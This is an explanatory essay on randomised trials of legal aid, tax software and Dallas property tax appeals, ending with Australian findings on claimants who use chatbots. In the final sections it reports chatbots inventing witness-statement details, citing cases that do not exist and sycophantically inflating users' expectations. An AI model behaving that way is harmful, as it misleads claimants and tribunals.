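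Supervised students at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau represented claimants at these hearings, but more people asked for help than they could take on. From summer 2008 to spring 2010, Greiner and Pattanayak randomly chose which callers would be offered representation. Of 207 claimants, 78 received an offer and 129 received the names and telephone numbers of other organisations. More than 90% of those who received an offer ended up with a representative, compared with about 39% of the others, though missing records make the second figure uncertain.

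Claimants who were offered legal aid won 76% of the time, and those who were not won 72%. If the offer had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that wide about half the time. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the offer's effect runs from 6 percentage points worse to 16 points better. Adjusting for the claimants' backgrounds lowers the upper limit to 9 points better.

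These results make the 2006 estimate unlikely but do not rule it out. The offer changed whether a claimant had a representative in only about half of cases, so a true effect of 20 points from representation would produce a gap of about 10 points between the groups. Greiner and Pattanayak put the odds against a gap that large at about four to one, and higher after the adjustment. When they tried to estimate the effect of representation directly, the interval ran from 14 points worse to 23 points better, which they considered useless. A gain of a few points from the offer is still quite possible. That may not justify a semester of a law student's time, but it would be worth having from a tool that costs almost nothing.

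The offer's clearest effect was delay. Cases with an offer took 53 days from the first interview to the decision, compared with 37 for the others. After adjustment, the typical delay was about 12 days. The students needed time to investigate and prepare, and claimants needed time to sign an agreement and hand over information. About a third of the Bureau's clients had been wrongly refused by the state and would win on appeal, so for many of them the offer probably meant a longer wait for money they were owed. A chatbot would avoid most of this delay.

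Good drafting could do little to influence these hearings. The parties could submit a written argument, but they had to write it before hearing the evidence. Some examiners waited to read it until they had drafted their decision, if they read it at all, because they feared confusing the argument with the testimony.

### Evictions in New York and Massachusetts

Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, found a much larger effect in Manhattan's housing court. From September 1993 to June 1994, a paralegal approached tenants who were queuing to answer a landlord's claim for unpaid rent. Those with incomes low enough for legal aid met a lawyer from the Legal Aid Society, who checked that they faced eviction and would benefit from representation. An assistant then handed the lawyer a sealed envelope containing the tenant's random assignment.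 In total, 134 tenants were assigned a lawyer, and another 134 returned to their place in the queue. Volunteers from 17 law firms, mostly corporate lawyers with no experience of housing cases, represented the tenants, closely supervised by the Society's staff.

The court entered judgment against about 32% of the tenants in the offer group and 52% of the others. About 16% of the offer group failed to respond or appear, compared with 28% of the others. Courts usually enter judgment against tenants who don't appear, so getting people to court could explain more than half of the 20-point difference in judgments. Cases in the offer group took longer (111 days against 82) but produced fewer motions after judgment (13% against 29%), which tenants typically file to delay an eviction or undo a bad settlement.

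Only 75 of the 134 tenants in the offer group received a lawyer. The organisers had planned to give some of them only advice or a paralegal's help, but dropped the plan halfway and delivered the help unevenly. Five tenants in the other group found a lawyer on their own. Dividing the 20-point difference between the groups by the difference in representation (56% minus 4%) gives an effect of about 38 points for having a lawyer. This is probably too high, because some of the tenants without a lawyer may have had advice or a paralegal's help, and the calculation attributes any benefit from that to the lawyers. Seron and colleagues' headline figures are 22% for tenants with a lawyer and 51% for those without, a gap of 29 points. The 20-point difference is the safest figure because it depends only on the lottery.

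It is unclear what happened to the tenants afterwards, because the court's records show orders but not whether anyone had to leave or whether the landlord made the repairs.

A later trial had a different result. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports on a Massachusetts Housing Court where an overstretched legal aid office agreed to a random draw. Some tenants received an offer of a lawyer for the whole case, and the others received a referral to a "lawyer for the day", who helps people at court on the day of their hearing. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in who kept the home, the financial outcome or the burden on the court. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, 60% of the cases concerned unpaid rent, 27% misconduct and 12% people who had stayed on after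 a foreclosure.

The same team ran a companion trial in a Massachusetts District Court, a more general court that also hears evictions. *Randomized Evaluation*, by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, compares the two trials. In the District Court, a staff lawyer helped almost every tenant with the written answer to the landlord's claim and with requests for the landlord's documents. A random draw then decided which tenants would also be offered a lawyer for the rest of the case. About two-thirds of the tenants with that offer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those offered help only with the paperwork. This is the most useful of the four trials for judging AI tools, because both groups had competent paperwork.

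Non-randomised research on tenants in a California court also suggests that help with paperwork alone achieves little. Help with drafting the reply to an eviction claim had no measurable effect on how cases ended, although differences between the tenants who got help and those who didn't could have hidden a benefit.

New York City has since introduced free lawyers for tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. Cassidy and Currie, in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, used the programme's gradual roll-out to study cases from 2016 to 2019. Tenants who gained a lawyer were less likely to receive a possession judgment or an eviction warrant, and the court ordered them to pay less. The programme did not assign lawyers by lottery, but the results agree with those from the 1990s.

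Help on this scale can have costs that would not show up in a trial with a few hundred people. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the programme's introduction. A benefits agency has no comparable price to raise, but an insurer that paid many more claims could similarly raise its premiums.

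### Why the results differ

The trials' results differ partly because people who weren't offered a lawyer or representative received different amounts of help. In New York they went back to the queue and only 4% found a lawyer, so the trial came close to comparing having a lawyer with having none. In the Boston unemployment trial, about 39% of people without an offer found a representative, and in the Massachusetts Housing Court they had access to a lawyer for the day. A smaller difference in help between the two groups makes an effect harder to detect, even if the help works.

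This cannot explain the District Court, where the tenants without an offer also had a lawyer's help but did far worse than those with one. The kind of help may explain the difference. A lawyer for the day is present when the tenant faces the landlord's lawyer and decides whether to settle, while a tenant who only has a well-drafted answer must do this alone. The two courts differed in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. But if this explanation is right, a few hours of help at the hearing could help tenants more than a larger amount of help with documents.

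The trials also reached different people. Harvard's students waited for claimants to phone them. Callers who were not offered help won 65% of their appeals against a refusal, compared with about 47% for such claimants across Massachusetts. When defending an award against their employer, they won 83% of the time, compared with 75%. These callers either had unusually strong cases or were unusually capable, and Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that this was a large part of why the offer made so little difference. In New York, staff approached people in a queue and a lawyer selected those who would benefit. The District Court programme also sought out its tenants early and screened them.

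People who seek out a chatbot probably resemble Harvard's callers more than the tenants in the queue. If so, the first users of AI tools may be people who would have done fairly well without them, and the tools would help more if advisers or agencies brought them to people who had not asked.

The effect of representation also depends on how much the decision-maker does for the claimant. The unemployment examiners asked the first questions themselves and worked from documents that the claims adjuster had gathered. In the Massachusetts Housing Court, cases went straight to mediation with a court official called a housing specialist, who investigated, predicted how a judge would rule, and pushed both sides to settle. If a case didn't settle, the judge pressed for a settlement too. Neither setting left a representative much room to change the outcome.

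However, lawyers still made a large difference in the New York trial, even though the court assigned its cases to three judges with a reputation for helping people without lawyers. This was probably because much of the lawyers' work took place outside the courtroom. A judge can explain the procedure to a tenant but cannot do this work for her. The lawyers worked out how much rent the tenant really owed, negotiated time to pay and claimed reductions for repairs the landlord had not made. When the welfare office had paid too little, or had paid the wrong landlord, they took it up with the office or went to court over it.

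The Massachusetts result could understate how much a representative adds in a PIP appeal. The tribunal asks the questions, as the Massachusetts examiners do, but the medical evidence may not have been gathered beforehand.

The lawyers' manner may have mattered too. Greiner and colleagues describe the District Court lawyers as aggressive, confrontational and even scary. A landlord who meets such a lawyer may decide that the eviction isn't worth the trouble. A chatbot's letter poses no comparable threat once landlords know that anyone can produce one.

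### Knowing the law or knowing the tribunal

None of these trials compared lawyers with other helpers, but there is some evidence that a law degree is not what matters most. The political scientist Herbert Kritzer watched unemployment hearings in Wisconsin in the 1990s and found that few lawyers took such cases, because the fees were low, and that many who did were unfamiliar with the judges or the eligibility rules. Greiner and Pattanayak note that he and other researchers concluded that union representatives, paralegals and law students could be effective advocates. Their evidence has all the selection problems described above, and Kritzer also saw first-year law students struggle to question witnesses.

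The New York volunteers are a better test in one respect, because most were corporate lawyers who handled one or two of the trial's cases in a field with a reputation for being obscure. They could read a statute, but they relied on the Legal Aid Society's staff to know how the housing court worked. The staff helped them plan each case, and a paralegal dealt with the welfare side. In answer to Seron and colleagues, the staff attributed the lawyers' success to familiarity with the court's legal culture. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the volunteers and how much from the experienced staff who supported them.

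If representation helps mainly because of local knowledge, an AI tool could in principle supply much of it. Seron and colleagues thought paralegals might do well in housing cases because the law is obscure but the same issues keep coming up. A narrow range of recurring problems also suits software. But they could not rule out that a lawyer's mere appearance in court was the decisive factor.

The study's original design sorted tenants into those who needed a lawyer, those who needed a paralegal's help with documents and agencies, and those who needed only advice. The paralegal group was to include people articulate enough to deal with the court themselves. Staff gave up on this plan because they could not tell which cases needed a lawyer. Any service that uses a chatbot for simple cases and human advisers for difficult ones will face the same problem.

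### Which parts of the work a text tool could do

Much of the Harvard students' work for an hour-long hearing was not writing. They copied the state's file, interviewed the claimant, tried to obtain the employer's records, researched the law, and looked for witnesses. With a supervisor, they decided whether a witness should attend or send a written statement. They rehearsed the claimant's testimony and the questions the employer might ask. At the hearing, they introduced documents, asked questions the examiner had left out, and made a closing statement.

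The table sorts this work, and the New York lawyers' work, by how much of it a tool that only produces text could do.

| Task | What a text tool can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision, the deadline and the rules | Nearly all of it | Reading the letter and acting in time |
| Research the law and write the appeal | Most of it | Supplying the facts and noticing mistakes |
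| Work out what someone owes | Most of it, given the right papers | Finding the papers |
| Get records, medical letters and witnesses | Draft the requests | Chasing replies, paying fees and persuading people |
| Prepare for questions | Rehearse likely ones | Remembering the answers under pressure |
| Negotiate with the other side or another agency | Draft offers and replies | Knowing when to give way and making a threat believable |
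| Speak at the hearing | Write notes and a closing statement | Listening, answering and asking follow-up questions |

A program that can send emails or make phone calls could handle some of the follow-up, though it could not make a doctor write a letter.

Some of the work also depends on knowing when not to write to the employer. Greiner and Pattanayak report that students sometimes had claimants request their own personnel files so that the Bureau would not have to send a letter. A formal request might have reminded the employer about the hearing and prompted it to bring a lawyer. A claimant who asks a chatbot for help getting the file will probably get a formal letter, which could have the same effect.

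When the other side is an agency that relies mostly on its written decision, fewer of these tasks arise, and rehearsing for the hearing may be the most valuable of them. Claimants could rehearse with a chatbot the night before. The tool would then improve their testimony more than their written argument. Examiners listen to testimony, but some of them put written argument aside.

The trials provide less evidence on the dispute rate. People in the Harvard trial had already received a decision and called a legal aid office, and the New York tenants were already in line to answer their landlords' claims. In Massachusetts, an appeal needed only a form that came with the decision, so drafting was hardly an obstacle to starting one. If a tool explained the decision and persuaded more people to return the form, an experiment that enrolled only people who had already responded could not detect the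 gain.

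## Who gained from tax preparation software and cheap property tax appeals

Tax research offers better evidence than the legal aid trials on how many more people act when help is cheap. Americans have used tax preparation software for decades, long enough to see who adopted it and what changed around it. Economists have also run two randomised experiments in Texas on helping homeowners appeal against their property tax assessments, one using letters and the other a chatbot.

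Property tax appeals are administrative disputes, but filing a tax return is not, because the agency has not yet decided anything. The history of tax preparation software is therefore better evidence of who uses cheap expert help, and who keeps the benefit, than of who wins disputes.

### What tax software does and who used it first

The user of a tax program types in wages, interest and family details. The program works out which rules apply, does the arithmetic, fills in the forms and sends them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The user still has to know the facts and keep the records. For example, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a payment through the tax system to people with low earnings, and a program can calculate it instantly. But a mother whose son spends part of each week at his grandmother's has to work out for herself whether he lived with her for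 more than half the year before the program can apply the rule.

In the early 2000s the economist Austan Goolsbee asked whether tax preparation software had made it unnecessary to simplify the tax rules. *Crisis in Tax Administration* (Brookings, 2004), which summarises his study, reports that he concluded it had not, because the people who lost most from complexity didn't use it. The software's users were mostly people who already knew how to use a computer, and they had not adopted it to escape a complicated return. Goolsbee thought the government could do more good by handling the simplest returns automatically, so that those taxpayers would not have to file.

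People who kept preparing their tax returns with pencil and paper may have been choosing sensibly. Tax Policy Center (2005) simulated what each preparation method costs in time and money, correcting for the fact that different kinds of people choose different methods. On average, each group had chosen the method that was cheapest for it, and software would have cost the pencil users more than their own method did. Someone can lose a lot to complicated rules and still find that learning to use a program would cost her more.

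By 2009, 92% of taxpayers used either software or a paid preparer, according to an IRS estimate that the Tax Policy Center cites. But software and preparers reached different people. The Brookings volume reports that preparers disproportionately served the elderly and people with little education, and that 2 million of their customers filed the simplest form, which was one page long.

### More people claimed, and preparers took a share

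The best evidence that cheaper filing helped poor people comes from Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches (2007), in *Electronic filing, tax preparers and participation in the Earned Income Tax Credit*. Because states introduced electronic filing at different times, they could compare EITC participation in states that had it with participation in states that did not yet, and they found that electronic filing raised participation.

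Few of the new claimants filed from home. Paid preparers filed most EITC recipients' returns and, Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches note, often charged significant fees. Electronic filing probably made low-income customers more profitable, giving preparers a reason to seek them out. The Progressive Policy Institute describes a study estimating that EITC recipients spent $1.75 billion on tax preparation and related services. Preparers' offices clustered in poor neighbourhoods, and recipients in Washington, D.C. gave up an average of 10% of their credit.

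Someone who would never have claimed the credit is far better off with 90% of it than with nothing, but someone who would have claimed anyway is worse off for paying the fee unless the service saves her enough time and worry. These groups are much the same as the entrants and switchers in Shah and Levy's model. Because a service can attract both, it can raise take-up among poor people while also taking money from them.

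Jacob Goldin argues in *Tax Benefit Complexity and Take-up* that software and preparers remove most of the complexity that stops people from claiming the EITC, though they do not remove every barrier to tax benefits in general. If so, the remaining problem is that some people do not file a return. In a large field experiment that supports this, reported in *Tax Filing and Take-Up*, Goldin and colleagues found that IRS letters about free tax preparation modestly increased filing. A large share of the new filers claimed the credit, even though the letters were not designed to promote it.

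The IRS then tried offering the software itself. Congress provided $15 million in 2022 to design a free government filing system, and the IRS piloted one, Direct File, in 2024, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026). The IRS accepted 140,803 Direct File returns in the pilot and 296,531 a year later, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Says Direct File Won’t Be Around for 2026 Tax Filing Season* (2025). Nextgov's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025) reports that only about 1% of eligible people used it. The Treasury suspended the program, citing low use and high cost, which IBFD's *US Treasury Ends Direct File Among States, Restoring Prior Free File Option* puts at $138 per return.

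Direct File had only two seasons, and its cost per return would probably have fallen as more people used it. Users praised it as easy and quick, according to the Daily Herald, but companies that earn billions from tax software opposed it, and Republican lawmakers called it a waste because free programs already existed. Even so, its record shows that putting a free tool online may not close a gap, because most of the people it could have helped did not use it and the companies selling the alternative had good reason to want it shut down.

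### Whether software made the rules more complicated

Zelenak argues in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* that Congress avoided imposing difficult calculations on large numbers of people when they worked out returns by hand, but that this restraint weakened and then disappeared as software spread. His main examples are the alternative minimum tax, a second calculation meant to stop people with many deductions from paying too little, and credits that shrink as income rises. Software users hardly notice either, but the income tax becomes what Zelenak calls a "black box" because they cannot follow how the program reached the result or plan around it.

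If he is right, people without software are worse off than before it existed, because they must do calculations by hand that Congress no longer expects anyone to do that way. The *Tax Filing Expert Letter* (2016), from a group of experts who supported a bill for free government software, made a similar point, calling electronic filing "a virtual requirement".

There is little evidence that software made the tax code more complicated. The code did become more complicated after 1986 as software spread, but according to another Tax Policy Center commentary, a causal link probably cannot be proved. The commentary cites one clue, the economist Amy Finkelstein's finding that tolls were as much as 40% higher than they would otherwise have been where drivers paid electronically, because they did not notice the cost. It also points out that much of the complexity exists to cut taxes, and that interest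 groups would lobby for tax breaks with or without software.

The same could happen with disputes, because an agency that expects most claimants to have a chatbot has less reason to keep its forms short enough to fill out without one.

### Filing a return and defending it

The IRS does many of its audits by mail. Suppose it writes to the mother in the earlier example and asks her to prove that her son lived with her. She needs a letter from his school or doctor with the right address and dates, and she has to send it before the deadline. The legal aid advisers did these tasks for their clients, but the software that prepared her return does not, even if the return was correct.

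The Brookings volume lists complicated and unstable living arrangements, and definitions of a dependent child that differ between federal programmes, among the main difficulties for low-income filers. Goldin's conclusion that software removes most of the EITC's complexity can still be right, because it is about claiming the credit, whereas the difficulties that software leaves to the user are the ones that come up in an audit.

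Paid help with filing may leave people with more to defend in an audit. *Seeking professional Advice* finds that the IRS made larger adjustments to audited returns from paid preparers than to those people prepared themselves, by about $1,032 for unmarried women and $8,672 for married filers over 50. Returns from volunteers in a free tax assistance programme showed no such increase. Preparers' customers may have more complicated finances, but preparers also have an incentive to claim large refunds to attract customers, who must repay any amount the IRS disallows.

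Low-income taxpayer clinics represent people in audits for free or for a small fee. Simply comparing their clients with people who answered the IRS alone would overstate the clinics' effect, because the clients would have tended to do better anyway. Still, clinics come closer than tax software to providing what a claimant needs in a dispute.

### Who appeals against a property tax assessment

A US property tax bill depends on a local assessor's estimate of the home's value, and owners can appeal if they think the estimate is too high. The system overcharges some groups even before anyone appeals. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2021) found that Black and Hispanic residents bear a 10–13% higher tax burden than others for the same public services, even where the official tax rate is identical. Just over half of the gap arises between neighbourhoods, because assessments reflect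 neighbourhood differences less than market prices do.

Appeals could correct excessive property taxes one home at a time, but the owners who pay too much appeal less often. KERO's *Study of property taxes nationwide finds racial inequalities* reports that the same research found that Black homeowners in Chicago were significantly less likely to appeal, and that the results of appeals differed by race. *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) used a survey experiment with Indiana homeowners and found that lack of information and an expectation of discrimination both contributed to the racial gap in appeals.

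The most detailed evidence on how hard it is to appeal comes from *My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020), which examines the 2020 property tax appeals, called protests, in Dallas County, Texas. The county proposes a value in the spring, and owners have a month to object online or by post. Most argue that a similar house nearby sold for less. There is no fee, and an owner who misses the hearing loses only the protest. About 8.4% of owners protested on their own that year, and another 8.4% did so through an agent. The combined rate was 42.0% for homes worth over $500,000 and 8.9% for homes worth less than $100,000. Nearly 70% of the protests that owners filed themselves succeeded, with average savings of $485 in the first year.

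Surprisingly few people use a free procedure with those odds. To find out why, Nathan and colleagues first measured how strongly owners respond to potential tax savings. Texas limits the yearly rise in the taxable value of a main home to 10%. If the county's proposed value is $10,000 above that limit, the first $10,000 of any reduction saves the owner nothing. They compared owners just below and just above the limit and estimated that each extra $100 in tax savings raises the chance of protesting by 2.14 percentage points.

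The researchers then sent letters that made protesting easier. After adjusting for unopened letters, they found that the more helpful version raised the chance of protesting by 4.98 percentage points. An extra $232 in savings would have had the same effect (4.98 ÷ 2.14 × $100), so for the average owner the hassle of protesting is equivalent to losing at least that much.

A cost of $232 deters some owners from protesting but not others. For homes of three values, the table assumes the county's average tax rate of 2.01%, a 69.7% chance that a protest succeeds, and a saving of 8.2% of the tax bill if it does. Real savings vary, so the figures are only a rough guide.

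| Home value | Yearly tax | Saving if the protest succeeds | Expected saving | Worth $232 of hassle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2,010 | $165 | $115 | No |
| $200,000 | $4,020 | $330 | $230 | Roughly break-even |
| $500,000 | $10,050 | $824 | $574 | Yes |

Much of the difference between rich and poor owners could therefore arise without anyone treating them differently. If a tool halved the hassle, protesting would become worthwhile for homes worth about $100,000 or more, and nearly all the new protests would come from the cheaper half of the table. This is the simplest argument for expecting AI to narrow the gap.

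### What the letters changed

The letters went to 50,394 households, which Nathan and colleagues drew at random from 78,462 that had not yet protested. The basic letter pointed owners to a website with step-by-step instructions. The fuller version added an argument the owner could copy into the form, with the address and price of a similar house that had recently sold for less.

Among households that received no letter, 8.67% protested. The basic letter raised that rate by 1.79 percentage points and the fuller letter by 3.51. The fuller letter also raised the number of successful protests per 100 households from 6.8 to 9.4, almost entirely because more people protested. About 75% of the extra protests succeeded, compared with 78% of protests without a letter. The owners who protested because of the letter therefore had cases about as good as those of owners who protested unprompted, so at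 least in Dallas, cheap help did not bring in many hopeless claims.

The 75% success rate in Dallas shows that the county was willing to lower values, but it doesn't show that the original values were wrong. The county estimates values with statistical models and has no exact figure to defend. Owners sometimes protested even when an independent estimate put their home above the official value. In the accompanying survey, 55.9% of those who explained their decision mentioned that their taxes were too high.

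Many owners seem to have used the ready-made argument word for word. Among those who protested online, the fuller letter raised the share who entered almost exactly the suggested home value from about 3% to about 18%. Some owners wrote to thank the researchers, saying they had wanted to protest for years but had not known how.

The effect on inequality depends on who gets the letter. Hispanic owners were 3.61 percentage points less likely to protest on their own than White owners with the same tax bill. The fuller letter raised the protest rate among Hispanic owners by 2.55 percentage points, about 70% of that gap. Nathan and colleagues suggest sending such letters to the groups that protest least.

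If the county sent the letter to everyone, the gap in protest rates would probably grow. The average gain was 3.51 points and Hispanic owners made up about a fifth of the sample, so other owners must have gained about 3.75 points. The gap would therefore widen by about 1.2 points, although the ratio between the two groups' rates might not change much, since Hispanic owners started from a lower rate. A general-purpose chatbot is also available to everyone, but people have to seek it out.

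### A chatbot in the same county

Six years later, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, tested a chatbot in Dallas County. The study's registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026), describes a plan to send 45,200 households postcards with the address of a website about appealing. All visitors could see information about their own property, instructions for filing and evidence to support a protest. A random half could also ask a chatbot questions about their case.

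The final sample was 645 households. Of those offered the chatbot, 78% started a conversation. With the chatbot, 50.5% of households filed a protest on their own, compared with 41.4% without it. This is a large gain given that the other group already had good written guidance. Holz and colleagues conclude that the chatbot mainly helped people judge the information they had and act on it. According to a summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, owners with the chatbot spent 17.3 minutes on the site, compared with 12.1 for the others, and more often uploaded their own evidence instead of relying on the ready-made report.

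However, the chatbot increased filing less among owners who were less educated, had cheaper homes or belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few households, and not all of these differences are statistically significant. Holz and colleagues treat them as suggestive evidence that the chatbot widened existing gaps.

That result goes against the reasoning from the table, in which a lower cost of filing mostly helps owners of cheaper homes. One explanation is that the website had already removed most of the hassle for everyone. Owners still had to decide whether a protest was worthwhile and which sales to cite, and better-educated owners may have asked better questions and made better use of the answers. Another possible explanation is that owners of cheap homes have less to gain, so a good adviser would tell some of them not to bother. Filing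 rates can't distinguish good advice from a failure to help, and the answer will depend partly on which protests succeed.

The people in the chatbot study were also unusual because, even without the chatbot, they protested at nearly five times the rate of households that received no letter in 2020. By a rough calculation, the chatbot added about 29 protests among the roughly 22,600 households whose postcards led to that version of the site, or 0.13 for every 100. The fuller letter added 3.5 for every 100. The comparison favors the letter, since it leaves out any effect of the website itself and some households had already filed before the postcard came. But the gap is so wide that delivering a finished argument to people who had not asked for one, as the letter did, probably matters more than the quality of the tool.

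### Agents, apps and commissions

Homeowners could hire help with property tax appeals long before chatbots existed. Texas agents charge a flat fee, up to 50% of the savings, or both. In 2020, one Dallas firm charged a flat fee of $139 for homes worth less than $200,000, more than the table's expected saving on a $100,000 home. A commission costs the owner nothing if the protest fails, but half of a $165 saving is only $82.50, so agents have more reason to look for owners of expensive homes.

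Agents' main strength is persistence, since many protest automatically every year. Of the owners who used an agent in 2019, 63% used one again in 2020, while only 29% of those who protested on their own in 2019 did so again. Large owners can do even better because they appeal on many properties at once. In Memphis, corporate landlords of single-family houses appealed at roughly six times the rate of homeowners, according to research by McCanless that the same summary cites. Agents and large owners both have some of the advantages that Galanter ascribed to regular parties, and a chatbot that an owner must remember to use before the deadline provides none of them.

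The price of help with property tax appeals is falling. Tx Tax, a service owned by the *Dallas Morning News*, sells a do-it-yourself report for $69. In *Why I Walked Away From the Dallas Morning News*, Goodrich, who runs a competing agency, describes buying one for his own house. He has since released a free tool, according to CandysDirt's *Property Tax Expert Launches Free Tool Ahead of May 15 Protest Deadline*. The owner of the $100,000 home would keep $46 of her expected $115 saving with the report and all of it with the free tool, before counting her time.

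Lack of knowledge, rather than price, may be what stops her. Ownwell, another paid service, surveyed Texas homeowners and found that 53% did not know they could protest (CultureMap Austin, *Half of Texas homeowners don't know they can protest taxes, study says*). Ownwell profits from that message, but the thank-you notes to the Dallas researchers suggest that ignorance of the procedure is common. In *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025), telling people how much they could expect to save also affected their decision to appeal. Telling them how often the richest 1% appeal made them think the system less fair but did not change what they did.

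### How far the comparison carries

Experience with tax software and property tax appeals suggests that AI tools will raise the dispute rate more than the success rate, and that people who are good with technology will benefit first. Others may catch up over time, often through an intermediary who keeps part of the money. Sending a tool with the argument already written to people who are probably losing out should narrow gaps more than offering a better tool that they have to find themselves.

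Most administrative disputes, however, are harder than a Dallas property tax protest. The evidence in a protest is a public sale price, which a researcher's algorithm could find for tens of thousands of homes, whereas a disability benefit appeal depends on private evidence that someone has to request from a doctor. Of the Dallas protests with a recorded outcome, 44% ended in an informal settlement, often after little more than a phone call or an email. A PIP claimant may wait months for a hearing she dreads, and a drafted argument would probably help her less than it helped the Dallas homeowners.

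Tax software also had two advantages over chatbots. It applies fixed rules, so its makers can check that its answers are right, and people use it every year, so they get used to it. Someone who loses a benefit may need a chatbot's help only once, with no earlier case to compare the advice against.

The experiments were also too small to make governments respond. The 2020 letters added at least 900 protests to the roughly 71,000 that owners of single-family homes filed that year, too few to force the county to change its procedures. Governments have responded where businesses file appeals in large numbers, as the Netherlands did when it curbed commission-based property tax appeals.

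When a local government needs to raise a fixed sum from property tax, each reduction one owner wins raises the rate for everyone else, including owners who never appeal. A tool that helps richer owners more would then raise poorer owners' bills, even if it also helped a few of them. A successful benefit appeal does not directly reduce anyone else's award, so unequal gains there would widen the gap between users and non-users without reducing non-users' payments.

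Accurate initial assessments would do more to help the owners least likely to use any tool. Goolsbee's proposal for automatic returns would have done something similar for income tax. AEI's *The AI Revolution in Property Tax Assessment* suggests that predictive AI could ease the workload of understaffed assessors and make taxation fairer. If assessors used it to correct disproportionately high assessments in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, owners there would pay less without having to appeal.

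## Who uses AI to prepare a claim, and how well

Everyone in the chatbot group of the 2026 Dallas trial had the same program, yet it seemed to help better-educated owners more. Access to a tool and skill in using it are separate advantages. A claimant has access if she owns a phone or computer, can get online and can afford the version she needs. Skill is harder to observe, and includes giving the program the right facts, noticing a wrong answer and knowing what to ask next. Counting users measures only access, and two groups that use chatbots equally often can still get very different help from them.

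### Applicants at Australia's workplace tribunal

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, hears unfair dismissal claims and "general protections" claims, in which workers allege that an employer acted against them for a prohibited reason, such as a complaint about pay. Its caseload has grown by more than 70% in three years, and its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, attributes this mainly to generative AI. In February 2026 the Commission hired Pivot Management Consulting to find out how people use AI tools. *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026), in the trade magazine HRD, reports that Pivot conducted 18 interviews, surveyed 408 applicants and 211 respondents (usually employers), and held workshops with Commission staff, advice services and small businesses.

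About 40% of the surveyed applicants (about 160 people) had used generative AI to prepare or manage their case. Of these, about 77% had used ChatGPT and about 60% relied on a free version.

The true share of users may be higher. Pivot found that applicants are more willing to admit using AI when they think nobody will hold it against them. Commission members, who decide the claims, reported signs of AI in 50–75% of the cases they handled in the six months to March 2026. But they counted AI use by either side, and they may have mistaken some well-written letters for a chatbot's work. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports a preliminary estimate that 40–50% of applicants use AI.

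In JUSTICE's UK survey, only one in six people with a legal dispute had used a chatbot for it. Much of the difference from Pivot's figure could come from whom the researchers asked, since JUSTICE included people who let the matter drop and Pivot surveyed people who had filed. If both figures described the same 600 people with a dispute, 100 of them would have used a chatbot. Those users would make up 40% of filers if, for example, 40 of them filed along with 60 of the other 500. In that case, 40% of chatbot users would have filed, against 12% of everyone else. The example shows how large the gap in filing rates between people with and without AI help could be. It doesn't measure AI's effect, because the two surveys covered different countries and kinds of dispute, and people who already mean to file have more reason to consult a chatbot.

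Pivot's other findings suggest that AI causes part of that gap. As Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) summarises them, the tools lower administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that used to stop some people from lodging a claim. They also give users a list of steps and an estimate of their chances, which makes them more confident about going ahead. The Fair Work Commission (2026) noted in May that more of its users had little or no experience of workplace relations, and that AI-generated content had often informed them. These newcomers resemble the entrants in Shah and Levy's model.

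### Checking the answer or accepting it

Pivot placed applicants on a spectrum from "GenAI-assisted" to "GenAI-dependent". Assisted users check the output against other sources and ask the program to argue against their case. Dependent users tend to accept a fluent, confident answer as it stands. Pivot found that dependent users were more likely to lodge weak claims and to expect too much money in a settlement, and that some cited cases that did not exist.

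In an invented example, a worker in Australia is dismissed after four months. She cannot claim unfair dismissal, which requires at least six months' service, but a chatbot may point her to a general protections claim, which has no minimum service period. Pivot found that AI tools often redirect ineligible applicants in this way, according to a law firm's summary, Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). Given the chatbot's correct answer, an assisted user would ask how the employer is likely to reply, and learn that the employer must have dismissed her for a prohibited reason. If her manager sacked her a week after she queried her overtime, she may have a good claim she would otherwise have missed. A dependent user given the same answer might file without any such reason, or with one the chatbot had suggested.

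Justice Hatcher tried this himself, according to Dynamic Business. He told ChatGPT that he had been dismissed and gave it a few basic facts. In under ten minutes he had an application, a suggestion that he could expect A$15,000 to A$40,000, and a witness statement containing "a substantially-invented story". Someone who checked the statement against her own memory would remove the inventions, which takes no legal knowledge. Newer models may invent less, but a program given only a few facts still has to leave gaps or fill them.

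Checking the law is harder. Anyone can search a free online database to see whether a case exists, but it takes more knowledge to tell whether the case supports the point or still applies. In a March draft of its guidance, the Fair Work Commission (2026) warned that AI may apply the law of another Australian jurisdiction or another country, or cite decisions that a higher court has since overturned. The Commission has required users to verify AI output since October. Barrister Ian Neil told McNamara (2026), in *FWC’s guidance note forces applicants to ‘stand behind’ AI*, that users must personally check every decision, statutory provision and piece of evidence that a document mentions, and he doubts that many applicants know the sources well enough to do so.

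Pivot also found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, strengthened applicants' belief in their own position and raised their expectations. Claimants can partly counter this for free by asking the chatbot to argue the employer's side, but only if they think to do so.

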